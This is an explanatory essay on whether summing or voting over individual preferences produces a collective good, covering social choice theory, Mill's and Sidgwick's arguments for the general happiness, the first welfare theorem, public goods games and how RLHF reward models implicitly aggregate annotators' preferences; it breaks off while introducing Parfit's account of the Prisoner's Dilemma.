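# Whether adding up individual preferences yields a collective good

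## The question and the terms it needs

Preference aggregation combines what many people want into a single ranking, score or choice, as every election does. Its formal study, social choice theory, began with two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting systems, and took its modern form in the 1950s with the economist Kenneth Arrow. Aggregation plays a larger role in moral philosophy, because utilitarians hold that people ought to maximise the total of everyone's welfare. Philosophers and economists still dispute whether a total, a vote or any other combination of individual preferences amounts to a good that a group shares, or to something that anyone has reason to bring about. The dispute is now also a practical one, because AI companies train language models on the pooled judgements of many people.

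Voting and adding up gains can favor different options, even in a group of three. Ruth, Sam and Tess must choose between option A and option B. Ruth and Sam each gain 1 from A and nothing from B, while Tess gains 5 from B and nothing from A. A wins the vote by two to one, but B produces the larger total gain, 5 compared with 2. Which result, if either, is the collective good of the three?

A theorem lends some support to the view that the vote went wrong because it ignored how much Tess had at stake. A voter's stake is the difference in utility between the outcome she prefers and the other one. When all stakes are equal, majority rule yields the highest total utility and leaves the fewest voters on the losing side. When stakes differ, the highest total comes from a weighted majority rule, in which each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed this in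 2010, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. If Ruth and Sam get one vote each and Tess gets five, B wins. But the theorem only shows how to reach the largest total, so someone who doubts that the largest total is the good of the three has no reason to accept the weights.

A theorem also supports the plain vote. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to voters' changes of mind in the direction of the change. Weighted voting gives up the equal treatment of voters. Here it does so completely, because Tess's five votes outnumber the others' two and she gets her way whatever they want. A utilitarian can reply that the weights treat every unit of gain alike, whoever receives it, and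 that this is the equality that counts, but neither theorem shows whether it is.

Voting and summing are both aggregation rules, procedures that turn many people's preferences or utilities into one ranking, score or choice. For votes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines such a rule as a function, which one can picture as a table that lists a group decision for every possible combination of ballots. Three voters choosing between two options, with no abstentions, can produce eight combinations. For each one, the group can pick A, pick B or tie, so there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, ways to fill in the table. Many of these rules are unreasonable, such as one that lets a single voter decide every outcome or one that picks whichever option most people opposed, but all of them fit the instruction "combine their preferences". The utilitarian sum is not among the 6,561 because it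 requires amounts of utility, and these ballots record only which option each voter prefers.

### What the numbers record

The case gives the gains as 1 and 5, but an observer has only a preference signal. This is an observable sign of what someone prefers, such as a choice, a vote, a rating, or a comparison of two things. Tess's ballot looks the same whether she stands to gain 5 or 0.05.

Preferences also differ in what they are about. A self-regarding preference concerns how one's own life goes, but many preferences concern other things. In a story by the economist Amartya Sen, a man called Prude would like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and the outcome he likes least is that another man, Lewd, reads it. Prude's preference is real, but it is largely about Lewd. Similarly, if Tess votes for B because she believes B will do Ruth and Sam good in the long run, her vote is no evidence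 that B benefits her. Adding 5 to the total for her would then count a gain she never receives.

The total is supposed to measure welfare, or well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as friendship, and which view is right affects whether anyone can add welfare up.

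Utilities are numbers that economists assign to preferences or to welfare. Ordinal utilities record only an order. If Tess's utilities are ordinal, 5 for B and 0 for A gives the same information as 1,000 for B and 999 for A. With cardinal utilities, the size of the differences is also meaningful, so a move from 0 to 4 is twice the improvement of a move from 0 to 2.

Even cardinal utility is not enough to justify the sum. Like a temperature scale, one person's cardinal scale has a zero and a unit set by convention. If we measure Tess's welfare in units ten times as large, her gain falls from 5 to 0.5 and A has the larger total, though nothing in her life has changed. To say that B really has the larger total, we need an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that Tess gains more than Ruth does, in this case five times as much. In the framework that Sen worked out in 1970, a utilitarian sum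 requires a common unit for everybody but not a common zero. It therefore does not require knowing who is better off to begin with, so the case does not need to say whether Tess is rich or destitute.

Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Others think utilities can be compared once we decide what to compare, but that decision can change the answer. One proposal uses a common scale on which each person's least preferred outcome scores 0 and their most preferred scores 1. If A and B are the only outcomes, Ruth, Sam and Tess each gain exactly 1 from getting the option they prefer, so the 5 becomes a 1 and the sum picks the same option as the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such a scale may make comparisons empirically meaningful but doubts that it makes them fair, because it treats a modest person content with cheap food the same as someone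 satisfied only by caviar.

Perhaps a group can do without such comparisons, since the three managed to vote without them. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, examines the once popular claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare. He agrees with most current theorists that the claim is false on a narrow reading, but he accepts a revised version of it on a broader one.

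### From a signal to a reason

Someone who concludes that the group should have B is relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Tess's signals show that she prefers B, and Ruth's and Sam's signals show that they prefer A.
2. Each of them is better off with the option he or she prefers, Ruth and Sam by 1 and Tess by 5.
3. So the total welfare of the three is higher with B.
4. So B is better for the group.
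5. So anyone who can bring B about has a reason to do so.

The move from signals to welfare can fail even when the counting is correct. Tess may know too little about B or may have voted for somebody else's sake, and even a strong, well-informed wish is not in itself a benefit. Moving from separate gains to one total, and then to a verdict for the group, requires a common unit and a choice of rule, and changing the rule has already reversed the result once. The remaining move, from the total to a reason for anyone, is difficult because of the word "good".

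Saying that B is good for Tess means that it benefits her, while saying that B is good, without the "for", is a claim about what anyone has reason to promote. Piller (2014) reports in *What Is Goodness Good For?* that Derek Parfit distinguished the two by the reasons they give. What is good for someone gives that person self-interested reasons, while what is good gives reasons to everyone. Tess has a self-interested reason to want B, but Ruth does not. For Tess's gain of 5 to give Ruth a reason, the gain has to be good, and being good for Tess does not obviously make it so.

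John Taurek pressed this point in 1977 with a harder case, in which a rescuer can save five people or one other person but not all six. If the one person is told that it would be worse if the five died, he can ask what "worse" means here. It would be worse for each of the five if they died, and worse for him if he did. Piller adds that the people together do not form a further subject for whom more deaths are worse. Ruth can ask the same thing about B. She may accept the arithmetic and still ask for whom 5 is better than 2, and the only person anyone can point to is Tess.

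Utilitarians answer that Tess's being better off is itself a good thing, and that more of a good thing is better than less. John Stuart Mill's argument for the general happiness is the best-known attempt to justify that answer. Piller rejects Taurek's conclusion about whom to save but thinks there is something true in his position. According to Piller, both sides agree that people's welfare matters, but they disagree about whether it matters as something good for each person or as an amount of good that can be added up across people.

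Some philosophers deny that "good for" and "good" are separate evaluative notions. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that talk of "my own good" adds nothing, since a person who calls a pleasure good for her can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that her having it is good. Hurka (2021), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, similarly argues that any useful notion of "good for" is either merely descriptive or reduces to "simply good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Moore assumes what he set out to prove, namely that "good" alone is enough for every evaluative judgement. If Hurka is right, anyone who grants that B is good for Tess in an evaluative sense has already granted that something good happens when she gets it, which answers Ruth's question. But one must then show at the outset that Tess's getting what she wants is simply good, and her vote is hardly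 evidence of that.

Whether people who pursue their own interests will produce the largest total is a separate question about causes, though it is easy to confuse with the ones above. In the vote, each of the three pursued his or her own gain, and they ended up with the smaller total. Now suppose the gains are sums of money and the three can trade. Tess offers Ruth and Sam 2 each to vote for B and keeps 1 for herself, and all three do better than under A. Self-interest produces the larger total under one set of arrangements but not the other, and neither case shows whether the larger total was worth aiming at.

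### Why the question arises in training language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way of adjusting a language model after its first training on large amounts of text. People, usually paid annotators, pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use many such picks from many annotators to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the picks. The reward model gives any answer a single score, including answers that no annotator saw. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, while keeping it from drifting too far from the model they started with.

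According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this procedure rests on the assumption that annotators share an underlying sense of what a good answer is, so that conflicting picks are noise around a common truth. That is reasonable for some requests. If the task is to spot a mistake in a calculation, an annotator who prefers the faulty answer has made an error, and with enough careful annotators such errors should average out. But people also disagree when nobody has made an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and plural values as sources of disagreement that are not measurement error. No single score can then fit everybody, and fitting the reward model, though nobody designed it as an election, becomes a form of preference aggregation on Halpern and colleagues' account.

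Suppose three annotators, Ruth, Sam and Tess, compare two answers, A and B. Ruth and Sam pick A but barely care. Tess picks B and cares a lot. The data record two picks for A and one for B, but not how much each annotator cares, so a reward model fitted to these picks alone would score A above B, and training would make A more likely. This matches the result of a majority vote, though no one chose voting over adding up the strengths of their preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues more generally that RLHF settles disagreement between annotators only implicitly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the stronger claim that every training objective that learns from preferences defines some collective decision rule, whether or not its designers had one in mind.

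Other parts of the old argument apply here along with the choice of rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask which people judge the outputs, by what criteria, how developers combine the judgements, and how those judgements relate to people's actual preferences. The last question is more pressing here than with ballots, because developers often ask annotators which answer is more "helpful" or "unbiased". A choice made on those grounds need not be a self-regarding preference, let alone a measure of the annotator's welfare. Conitzer and colleagues also give an example of 23 ballots over three options in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners.

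It also matters who does the judging. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if developers train one reward model on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting system optimises an implicit aggregation rule, "not society's preferences". A more representative sample would help, but it would not show that a high-scoring answer is good for the people in the sample, or that anyone outside it has a reason to want a model that produces more such answers.

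## From each person's happiness to the general happiness

John Stuart Mill tried to get from each person's happiness to everybody's in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, an essay of 1861. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. He did not claim to have a proof in the ordinary sense. We can prove that a medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but this method runs out with ultimate ends, because people want those for themselves and not for what they lead to. Mill offered considerations that he thought would persuade a rational reader all the same. Critics and defenders alike tend to look for them in a single paragraph, the third of the chapter, as Alican (2022) notes in *Mill's Principle of Utility*. With the rest of the chapter compressed into the last two lines, the argument goes as follows:

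1. The only evidence anyone can give that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
2. Each person desires his or her own happiness, so far as it seems attainable.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. So the general happiness is a good to the aggregate of all persons.
5. People desire nothing as an end except happiness and whatever has become a part of their happiness.
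6. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting the general happiness is the standard of right conduct.

Line 1 rests on a comparison with the senses. Mill wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Readers have objected ever since that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring. Mill called desire evidence that something is desirable, rather than a definition of the word, which weakens the objection but leaves open how good the evidence is. Line 5 looks false, because people also want money, fame and virtue. Mill answered that a person who first wants money for what it buys may come to want it for itself, and that having it is by then part of his idea of happiness.

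In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907; first edition 1874), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick also rejected line 5, but he thought the argument had already failed at line 4. He argued that even if whatever people desire is desirable, it does not follow that the general happiness is desirable.

### What "a good to the aggregate" means

If we grant line 3 for Ruth, Sam and Tess, the three voters who had to choose between A and B, then Ruth's happiness is a good to Ruth, Sam's to Sam and Tess's to Tess. Mill's conclusion about the aggregate might mean that each of the three desires the general happiness, that the three as one body desire it, or that the sum of their happiness is itself a good.

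If Mill meant that each person desires the general happiness, the step fails, because line 3 could be true of three people who care nothing for one another. F. H. Bradley ridiculed this version in *Ethical Studies* (1876) by imagining pigs at a trough. Each pig wants its own food, so by Mill's reasoning each should want the food of all. Bradley argued that Mill's followers could conclude either that everybody desires his own pleasure, which repeats the premise, or that everybody desires everybody else's, which the premise does not support.

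Sidgwick's objection also applies to the idea of a group desire. Ruth, Sam and Tess each desire a different part of the general happiness. Their three desires don't add up to a desire for the whole, because none of them has that desire, and Sidgwick was sure that Mill would not credit an aggregate of people with a desire that no individual has. Committees and nations do seem to want things, but a group of that kind has some procedure for forming its aims, and what it wants depends on the procedure. If the three settle matters by majority vote, then as a body they want A, although B has the larger total. So even where a group can be said to desire something, it need not desire the greatest total.

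Mill denied having meant the claim that Bradley attacked. A correspondent named Henry Jones had quoted the sentence about the aggregate to him, and Mill replied on 13 June 1868 (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVI*, 1972). He wrote that he had not meant that every human being's happiness is a good to every other human being, though he thought it would be so in a good state of society and education. He had meant only that since A's happiness is a good, B's a good and C's a good, "the sum of all these goods must be a good."

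This answers the objection about the pigs. It also answers Sidgwick's point about desires, because Mill used desires only to reach line 3, as evidence about one person at a time, and then added up goods. No desire for the whole has to exist, just as a surveyor can add up the areas of three fields without being able to see them all at once.

But the letter also changes the argument. In *Utilitarianism* each person's happiness is a good *to that person*, while in the letter A's happiness is simply "a good".

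The missing words matter. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess have each lent a shopkeeper 10 pounds. He owes the three of them 30 pounds, and in that sense he owes 30 to the aggregate. But he owes Ruth only 10, and she has no right to collect Sam's 10. If "a good to the aggregate" works the same way, line 4 follows from line 3 only because it repeats line 3 in fewer words, and Ruth still has no reason to care about Sam's share.

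The argument in the letter is more ambitious. If Ruth's happiness is simply a good, rather than a good for Ruth, then a sum of such goods also seems to be a good, and anyone might have a reason to promote it. But this argument needs a premise that line 3 does not contain. Sidgwick's objection also remains. Mill put the principle forward as a rule of conduct, so he has to show that each individual ought to aim at the general happiness. The claim that the sum is a good establishes this only if everyone ought to aim at whatever is good, whoever enjoys it.

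### Whether goods add up like weights

Critics often accuse Mill of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of concluding that a whole has some property because each of its parts has it. But some inferences of this form are sound. If every crate in a stack has weight, so does the stack, because each crate keeps its weight when stacked and the stack's weight is the sum of the crates' weights. If one person can carry each crate, however, it doesn't follow that one person can carry them all, because their combined weight may be too great. So to assess the charge against Mill, we have to ask whether the goodness of happiness adds up as weight does.

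Mill believed that individual happiness adds up to a collective good. His clearest statement is in a footnote to chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism* (complete text in West 2006, *The Blackwell Guide to Mill's Utilitarianism*). Herbert Spencer had argued that utilitarianism presupposes the prior principle that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that it more correctly supposes that equal amounts of happiness are "equally desirable, whether felt by the same or by different persons". He added that any further principle behind this, if there is one, is only that the truths of arithmetic apply to happiness as they do to every other measurable quantity.

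This premise lets Mill add up the happiness of different people. If Ruth's happiness is a good of a certain size, then an equal amount of happiness for Sam is a good of the same size, and the two together are twice as good. Mill needs this premise because in the letter he claims only that a sum of goods is *a* good. It doesn't follow that a larger sum is better than a smaller one, and utilitarians hold that it is better in proportion to its size.

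The premise is open to dispute even if different people's happiness can be measured on one scale. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore, Sidgwick's former student, argued that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that being aware of something beautiful can be very valuable, although awareness by itself is worth little and so is a beautiful object that nobody ever sees. People who care how happiness is distributed will similarly say that the value of Mill's total depends on more than the amounts in it. Mill took the addition for granted, but the economist John Harsanyi later tried to derive a sum of utilities from conditions on rational choice.

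Mill's own account of his premise is more awkward for him than either objection. He told Spencer that the equal desirability of equal amounts of happiness is not a premise needed to support the principle of utility but "the very principle itself". If so, he cannot use it to get from line 3 to line 4 without assuming part of what the chapter is supposed to make convincing. Roger Crisp, in his 1997 guidebook to *Utilitarianism*, also thinks the step depends on unstated assumptions about impartiality and aggregation. Adding those assumptions makes the step valid, but it will convince only readers who already accept them.

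Henry West defends Mill against his critics in *An Introduction to Mill's Utilitarian Ethics*, and Alican devotes a whole chapter to the charge that Mill commits the fallacy of composition. Alican divides the charge into four scenarios and replies partly by asking what Mill meant by "the general happiness" and "the aggregate of all persons". This is sensible, since the charge is hard to assess until we know what the parts and the whole are. If the general happiness is just the happiness of particular people, taken together, Mill is not attributing a benefit to some further being called the aggregate. But as the example of the creditors shows, this reply defends Mill against a charge of bad logic without giving Ruth a reason to care about the total.

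A more promising defence appeals to what makes happiness desirable rather than to arithmetic. Suppose Ruth thinks her own happiness is worth having because of what it is like to be happy. Sam's happiness is like that too, so she has the same ground for thinking his is worth having. On this view, the argument does not infer from parts to whole. Each person learns from her own case that happiness is desirable, and the footnote about equal amounts only spells out what follows. Pain makes the idea plausible. Someone who shouts for help because her hand is caught in a door expects a stranger to see a reason to open it, so she does not seem to think that her pain is bad only from her own point of view.

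Mill's only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, and that evidence does not support this much. According to line 2, people desire *their own* happiness. If Ruth desires her own happiness, her desire is evidence that her own happiness is desirable. She may think it worth pursuing both because it is happiness and because it is hers. A defender of the argument has to show that the second reason is a mistake, and her desire for her own happiness cannot show that.

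In *Principia Ethica*, Moore used his attack on the phrase "my own good" to argue that egoism, the view that each person ought to aim only at his or her own happiness, contradicts itself. If it is good that I should have some pleasure, he argued, then it is simply good, and everyone else has as much reason as I do to aim at my having it. An egoist who calls each person's happiness the sole good must therefore hold that many different things are each the only good thing there is.

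This would justify dropping the words "to A", but it also raises an objection to Mill's line 3. If "a good to that person" means just "a good", line 3 goes far beyond its evidence, because Ruth's wanting her own happiness is weak evidence that Sam has a reason to promote it. If the phrase means only that Ruth wants the happiness, or that it would be hers, line 3 is safe but no longer contains any value to add up. Mill could avoid both problems by keeping a separate notion of what benefits a person, as most philosophers do. Line 3 would then have both evidence and content, but he would again face the problem raised by the creditors example.

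### Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence

Sidgwick accepted Mill's conclusion but thought the argument for it was missing a step. He had started out as a follower of Mill. In an account of how his views developed, which a later editor printed in the preface to *The Methods of Ethics*, he recalled being attracted to two of Mill's claims: that each man does seek his own happiness, and that each man ought to seek the general happiness. Mill's persuasive writing "veiled for a time the profound discrepancy" between them. Sidgwick came to think that closing this gap required a principle that people can see to be true on reflection, without deriving it from anything else.

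Principles of that kind are often empty. The principle that one ought to aim at the good is true but uninformative if "good" simply means what one ought to aim at. Sidgwick noted that Samuel Clarke, an early eighteenth-century English philosopher, had invited this objection by defining the good as what is fit and reasonable to do. Sidgwick avoided it by treating good as a quantity made up of parts.

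Sidgwick began with a single life. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods she enjoys at different times, and a difference in time alone is no reason to care more about one of them than another. Ruth may reasonably prefer a small pleasure today to a larger one next year if the larger one is uncertain, but not just because the small one comes sooner. Sidgwick called this principle the axiom of prudence. It applies to anything that can be present in larger or smaller amounts at different moments of a life, so, as he pointed out, it does not presuppose that pleasure is the only good.

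Sidgwick then carried out the same construction across people. He took universal good to consist of the goods of all individuals, including any animals that can feel. He held that no individual's good counts for more than anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good from helping one than from helping another. The Universe's point of view here is a way of ranking outcomes that does not depend on which person one is.

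So far this is only a claim about importance, and no duty follows from it. Sidgwick therefore added a second intuition, that as a rational being he is bound to aim at good generally and not merely at a part of it. From the two he derived the maxim of benevolence, which says that each of us is morally bound to regard the good of any other individual as much as our own, except insofar as we judge it to be smaller, or harder to know or achieve.

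Sidgwick can therefore answer Ruth, who accepted the arithmetic in favor of B but asked for whom the larger total is better. He can say that it does not have to be better *for* anyone in particular. B contains more universal good, and Ruth, as a rational being, ought to choose it even though she gives up the 1 she would have gained from A. Unlike Mill, who tried to reach the general happiness from people's desires, Sidgwick starts from an impartial standard, so his answer does not depend on what Ruth or anyone else wants. Impartial concern for everyone's good is not yet concern for everyone's pleasure, so he also needs a separate argument that happiness is the only ultimate good, which he gave in the next chapter of his book.

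The maxim is less strange in practice than it sounds, because Sidgwick saw impartial reasons for people to look after themselves and their families first. A person usually knows his own needs best and works hardest for himself, affection makes help more welcome, and most people can do most good for those close to them. So he did not think people should spread their kindness evenly over everyone. He read Jeremy Bentham's slogan that everybody is to count for one, and nobody for more than one, in the same way, as fixing how much each person's happiness counts towards the total without requiring people to give everyone equal attention.

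Sidgwick claimed that the axiom is as evident to him as the mathematical axiom that equals added to equals make equals. He accepted rules such as "I ought to keep my promises" but did not find them self-evident, because they seemed to him to need further justification. He also appealed to ordinary opinion, claiming that a plain man would say without hesitation that it is not morally right to seek his own happiness by sacrificing someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to any third person. Many people probably would say so, but they could still doubt that morality always determines what it is reasonable to do.

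Sidgwick admitted that he would have been less confident if earlier moralists, including Clarke and Immanuel Kant, had not broadly agreed with him. But he thought Kant had reached the right conclusion by a bad argument. Kant argued that nobody can consistently will a world in which people never help one another, because everyone will at some point need help. Sidgwick answered that a strong and independent man might well expect to gain more from a world in which all look after themselves, because helping others would give him more trouble than their help would save him. An argument that starts from what each person wants for himself fails for anyone who wants something different. Mill's argument has the same weakness, which is why Sidgwick asked people to accept the impartial standpoint directly.

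### What an egoist can refuse

It is unclear whether the axiom can convince someone who does not already accept it. Sidgwick saw that trying to prove a first principle to an egoist is odd. If the utilitarian derives his principle from the egoist's, then the egoist's principle is the real foundation, but if he ignores the egoist's principle, he is not addressing the egoist. Sidgwick therefore looked for an argument that grants the egoist's principle some validity but shows that it is only part of a wider one.

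Whether an argument can lead an egoist to accept the general happiness as the end depends on what the egoist says. Suppose Tess says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe as well as good for her, perhaps because nature designed her to seek it. She is then claiming that her happiness is part of universal good, and Sidgwick can fairly reply that an equal amount of Ruth's happiness is just as large a part. He can therefore lead Tess from her own claim to accepting everyone's happiness as the end.

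Now suppose Tess says only that she ought to take her own happiness as her ultimate end. She makes no claim about the universe, so she isn't committed to any view about Ruth. Sidgwick conceded that we then have no way to argue her out of her position, because we cannot prove that the difference between her happiness and another person's is not all-important for her. She can even accept his claim that neither matters more from an impartial standpoint, but deny that she has to take that standpoint when she decides what to do. She would then be rejecting his intuition that she is bound to aim at good generally.

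He took this seriously. He wrote that it is part of common sense that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental. Each person is concerned with the quality of her own existence in a way that she is not concerned with anyone else's, and he did not see how anyone could prove that this does not affect what it is rational for her to pursue.

Moore would reply that Tess's position makes no sense, because if her happiness is worth pursuing then it is good, and good for everyone to promote. But the egoist does not have to state her view in terms of what is good. She can say that each person ought to pursue his or her own happiness, as each chess player ought to try to win. White's reason to try to win gives Black no reason to help White, and the rules of chess involve no contradiction. Moore's argument works against an egoist who says that her happiness is the only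 good thing, but Tess has not said that.

Sidgwick also challenged the egoist by pointing out that, just as the utilitarian has to explain why anyone should give up his own happiness for another person's greater happiness, the egoist can be asked why she should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Tess thinks it irrational to ignore her own old age, but why should she care about feelings she does not have yet any more than about Ruth's? The question is harder to dismiss if David Hume and his followers were right that a person is only a connected series of experiences, because it is then unclear why one part of the series should be concerned with another part rather than with a different series.

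Derek Parfit later developed this parallel at length. It shows that egoism is a less stable position than it seems, since an egoist asks people to be impartial between times but refuses to be impartial between persons. It does not show that she should extend her concern to everyone, because she could just as consistently stop caring about her own future. Sidgwick raised the question but chose not to press it, on the ground that common sense does not require people to have reasons for pursuing their own interest.

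### Two principles of practical reason

Sidgwick could not be content to leave the egoist unconvinced, as another utilitarian might be, because he agreed that it is reasonable to aim at one's own happiness. When some reviewers took *The Methods of Ethics* for an attack on egoism, he replied in the preface to the second edition that he was no more convinced that aiming at happiness generally is reasonable than that aiming at one's own is. He called this the "Dualism of the Practical Reason" and traced it to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop who had taught that reasonable self-love and conscience are the two chief principles in human nature and that people are obliged to obey both.

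The conflict comes from the claim that one's own happiness is an end which it is irrational to sacrifice to any other. The axiom of prudence is weaker. It requires only that Ruth give her future the same weight as her present when she considers her own good, and a thorough utilitarian can do that while giving equal weight to everybody else's. Sidgwick thought that a person could find the axiom of benevolence self-evident and still believe the stronger claim, as he said he did himself. When the general good demands a real sacrifice, such a person acts against a principle he finds reasonable whether he makes the sacrifice or declines, so declining is not merely giving in to temptation.

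The two principles would never conflict if doing one's duty were always in one's own interest. Sidgwick therefore looked for some guarantee that it is. He allowed that law, public opinion and a troubled conscience often make duty and interest coincide. He also gave great weight to sympathy, and thought that selfish people usually enjoy life less than others because they care about so little. But he did not believe that any of this ensures they always coincide.

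His example was a man who must risk his life for the general good. The man may love one or two people so much that life would be worthless to him if he had saved it at the cost of their happiness, but the people he must risk his life for may be strangers. Sympathy may even conflict with duty, since most people feel it most strongly for a spouse, a child or a close friend, and duty can require them to sacrifice the happiness of these people to the general good.

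Religion could supply the guarantee that experience does not. If a just God rewards those who promote the general happiness and punishes those who do not, a rational egoist has enough reason to live as a utilitarian. Sidgwick had resigned his college fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer subscribe to the doctrines of the Church of England, and he would not assume such a God merely to make ethics more coherent. He looked for evidence instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, he and his wife Eleanor hoped their research into the paranormal would support belief in life after death, which they regarded as vital to morality, but the results were less conclusive than they had wished.

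Sidgwick did not think that people should give up morality if no such guarantee exists. They would still have sympathy, habit and an interest in living among others who keep the rules. But he concluded that where duty and self-interest still conflict, a person cannot use reason to choose between them and will act on whichever other impulse is stronger.

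## Whether people who each pursue their own good produce the general good

Sidgwick's conflict between duty and self-interest would matter less in practice if people who looked after themselves produced the general good anyway. Whether they do is a question about cause and effect. Even if they do, that gives them no reason to aim at the general good, just as pollinating orchards while collecting nectar gives bees no reason to aim at producing apples. To check whether they do, we must first decide what counts as the general good, because an outcome that leaves everyone better off than before may still fall short of the highest total good, and the highest total may be shared very unequally.

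### What Smith claimed for markets

Adam Smith made the most famous statement of the causal claim in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In his example, a merchant prefers to invest at home because he thinks his money is safer there, and he chooses the industry that produces the most valuable goods because he wants the profit. Smith took a society's annual revenue to be the market value of everything it produces in a year, so a merchant who raises the value of his own output also raises the society's revenue. Smith wrote that "an invisible hand" leads the merchant to promote an end he did not intend.

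Smith's addition is easier to defend than Mill's because a society's revenue is the sum of its members' revenues. But Smith adds up market values, which depend on what buyers can pay, so a diamond sold to a rich man may add more to the total than a winter's bread for a poor family.

Smith also claimed less than his admirers sometimes do. He wrote that a person pursuing his own interest "frequently" promotes the interest of society more effectively than when he means to promote it. Elsewhere in the book he gave governments the duty of providing certain public works and institutions. Essential Scholars (2022) points out that he thought no individual would find it worthwhile to build these, because "the profit could never repay the expence", though they might repay a great society many times over.

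### What the first welfare theorem proves

Economists have since proved the first welfare theorem, which many of them regard as a precise version of the invisible hand. In a competitive equilibrium, each person buys what she likes best among the things she can afford, and at the going prices the amounts people want to buy match the amounts for sale. According to the theorem, such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means that no other arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem requires that there is a market for everything people care about, that buyers and sellers are fully informed, that nobody is big enough to influence prices, and that there are no externalities, which are effects on other people that prices leave out, such as smoke from a factory.

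The proof is short if we assume that people produce nothing and only trade goods they already own. We then suppose that there is another division of the same goods that Ruth likes better and nobody likes less.

1. Ruth could not have afforded her new bundle at the equilibrium prices, or she would have bought it.
2. Nobody else's new bundle costs less than that person had to spend. Otherwise he could have bought it and used the change to get something he liked even better.
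3. So the new bundles together cost more than everybody had to spend.
4. But what everybody had to spend equals the value of all the goods, and the new bundles contain only those goods. So the imagined division is impossible.

These steps don't compare Ruth's gain with anyone else's loss, so the theorem cannot show that the equilibrium has the highest total welfare. Suppose bread is the only good, and Ruth owns nine loaves and Tess owns one. They have nothing to trade, and the outcome is efficient because Tess can gain a loaf only if Ruth loses one. If Tess is hungry and Ruth is full, giving Tess one of Ruth's loaves would almost certainly raise their total welfare, but it would harm Ruth slightly. It would also be efficient for Ruth to own all ten loaves, so an outcome's efficiency isn't evidence that the shares are fair either.

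In the vote between A and B, both options are also efficient unless the three voters can pay one another, because switching either way harms somebody. Even a perfect market therefore leaves the original question about the three voters unanswered.

### A game in which self-interest leaves everyone worse off

Smith's public works fall outside the theorem because they benefit people who have not paid for them. Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Four players each start with 10 units and decide separately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among the four. If a player contributes c and the four together contribute C, she ends with 10 − c + 0.4C.

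Each unit she contributes returns 0.4 to her and 0.4 to each of the other three. She loses 0.6 and they gain 1.2 between them. If every player either keeps everything or gives everything, her payoffs are:

| Other players who give | She keeps her 10 | She gives her 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 |

In every row, she gets 6 more by keeping than by giving. Four players who care only about their own payoffs will therefore keep everything and end with 10 each, though each would have 16 if all of them gave. The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but less than the number of players, because giving then increases the total but returns less to the giver than she put in.

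The outcome is inefficient when all four players keep, because they would all gain if everyone gave. But if three give and one keeps, the givers end with 12 each and the free-rider with 22, and this outcome is Pareto efficient. If the free-rider gave too, each player would end with 16 and the total would rise from 58 to 64, but the free-rider would lose 6. Anyone who thinks the free-rider should contribute has to appeal to the total or to fairness, because the outcome already meets the Pareto standard.

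*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier laboratory research in which people usually contributed a good deal at first and less in later rounds. The team had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and the same multiplier of 1.6. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in a similar experiment from 2006. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. The prompts set no goal, but o1-mini often explained that it was contributing nothing in order to maximise its own payoff. The paper's title overstates the pattern, because o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed 12.6 on its highest setting, close to GPT-4o's 13.7. The team could afford only one run of o3-mini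 on that setting, though. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

### What each does and what we do

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave a general account of such cases, starting from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately. Each gets ten years if both confess and two years if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve years. Each prisoner saves himself two years by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years more than if both had stayed silent.

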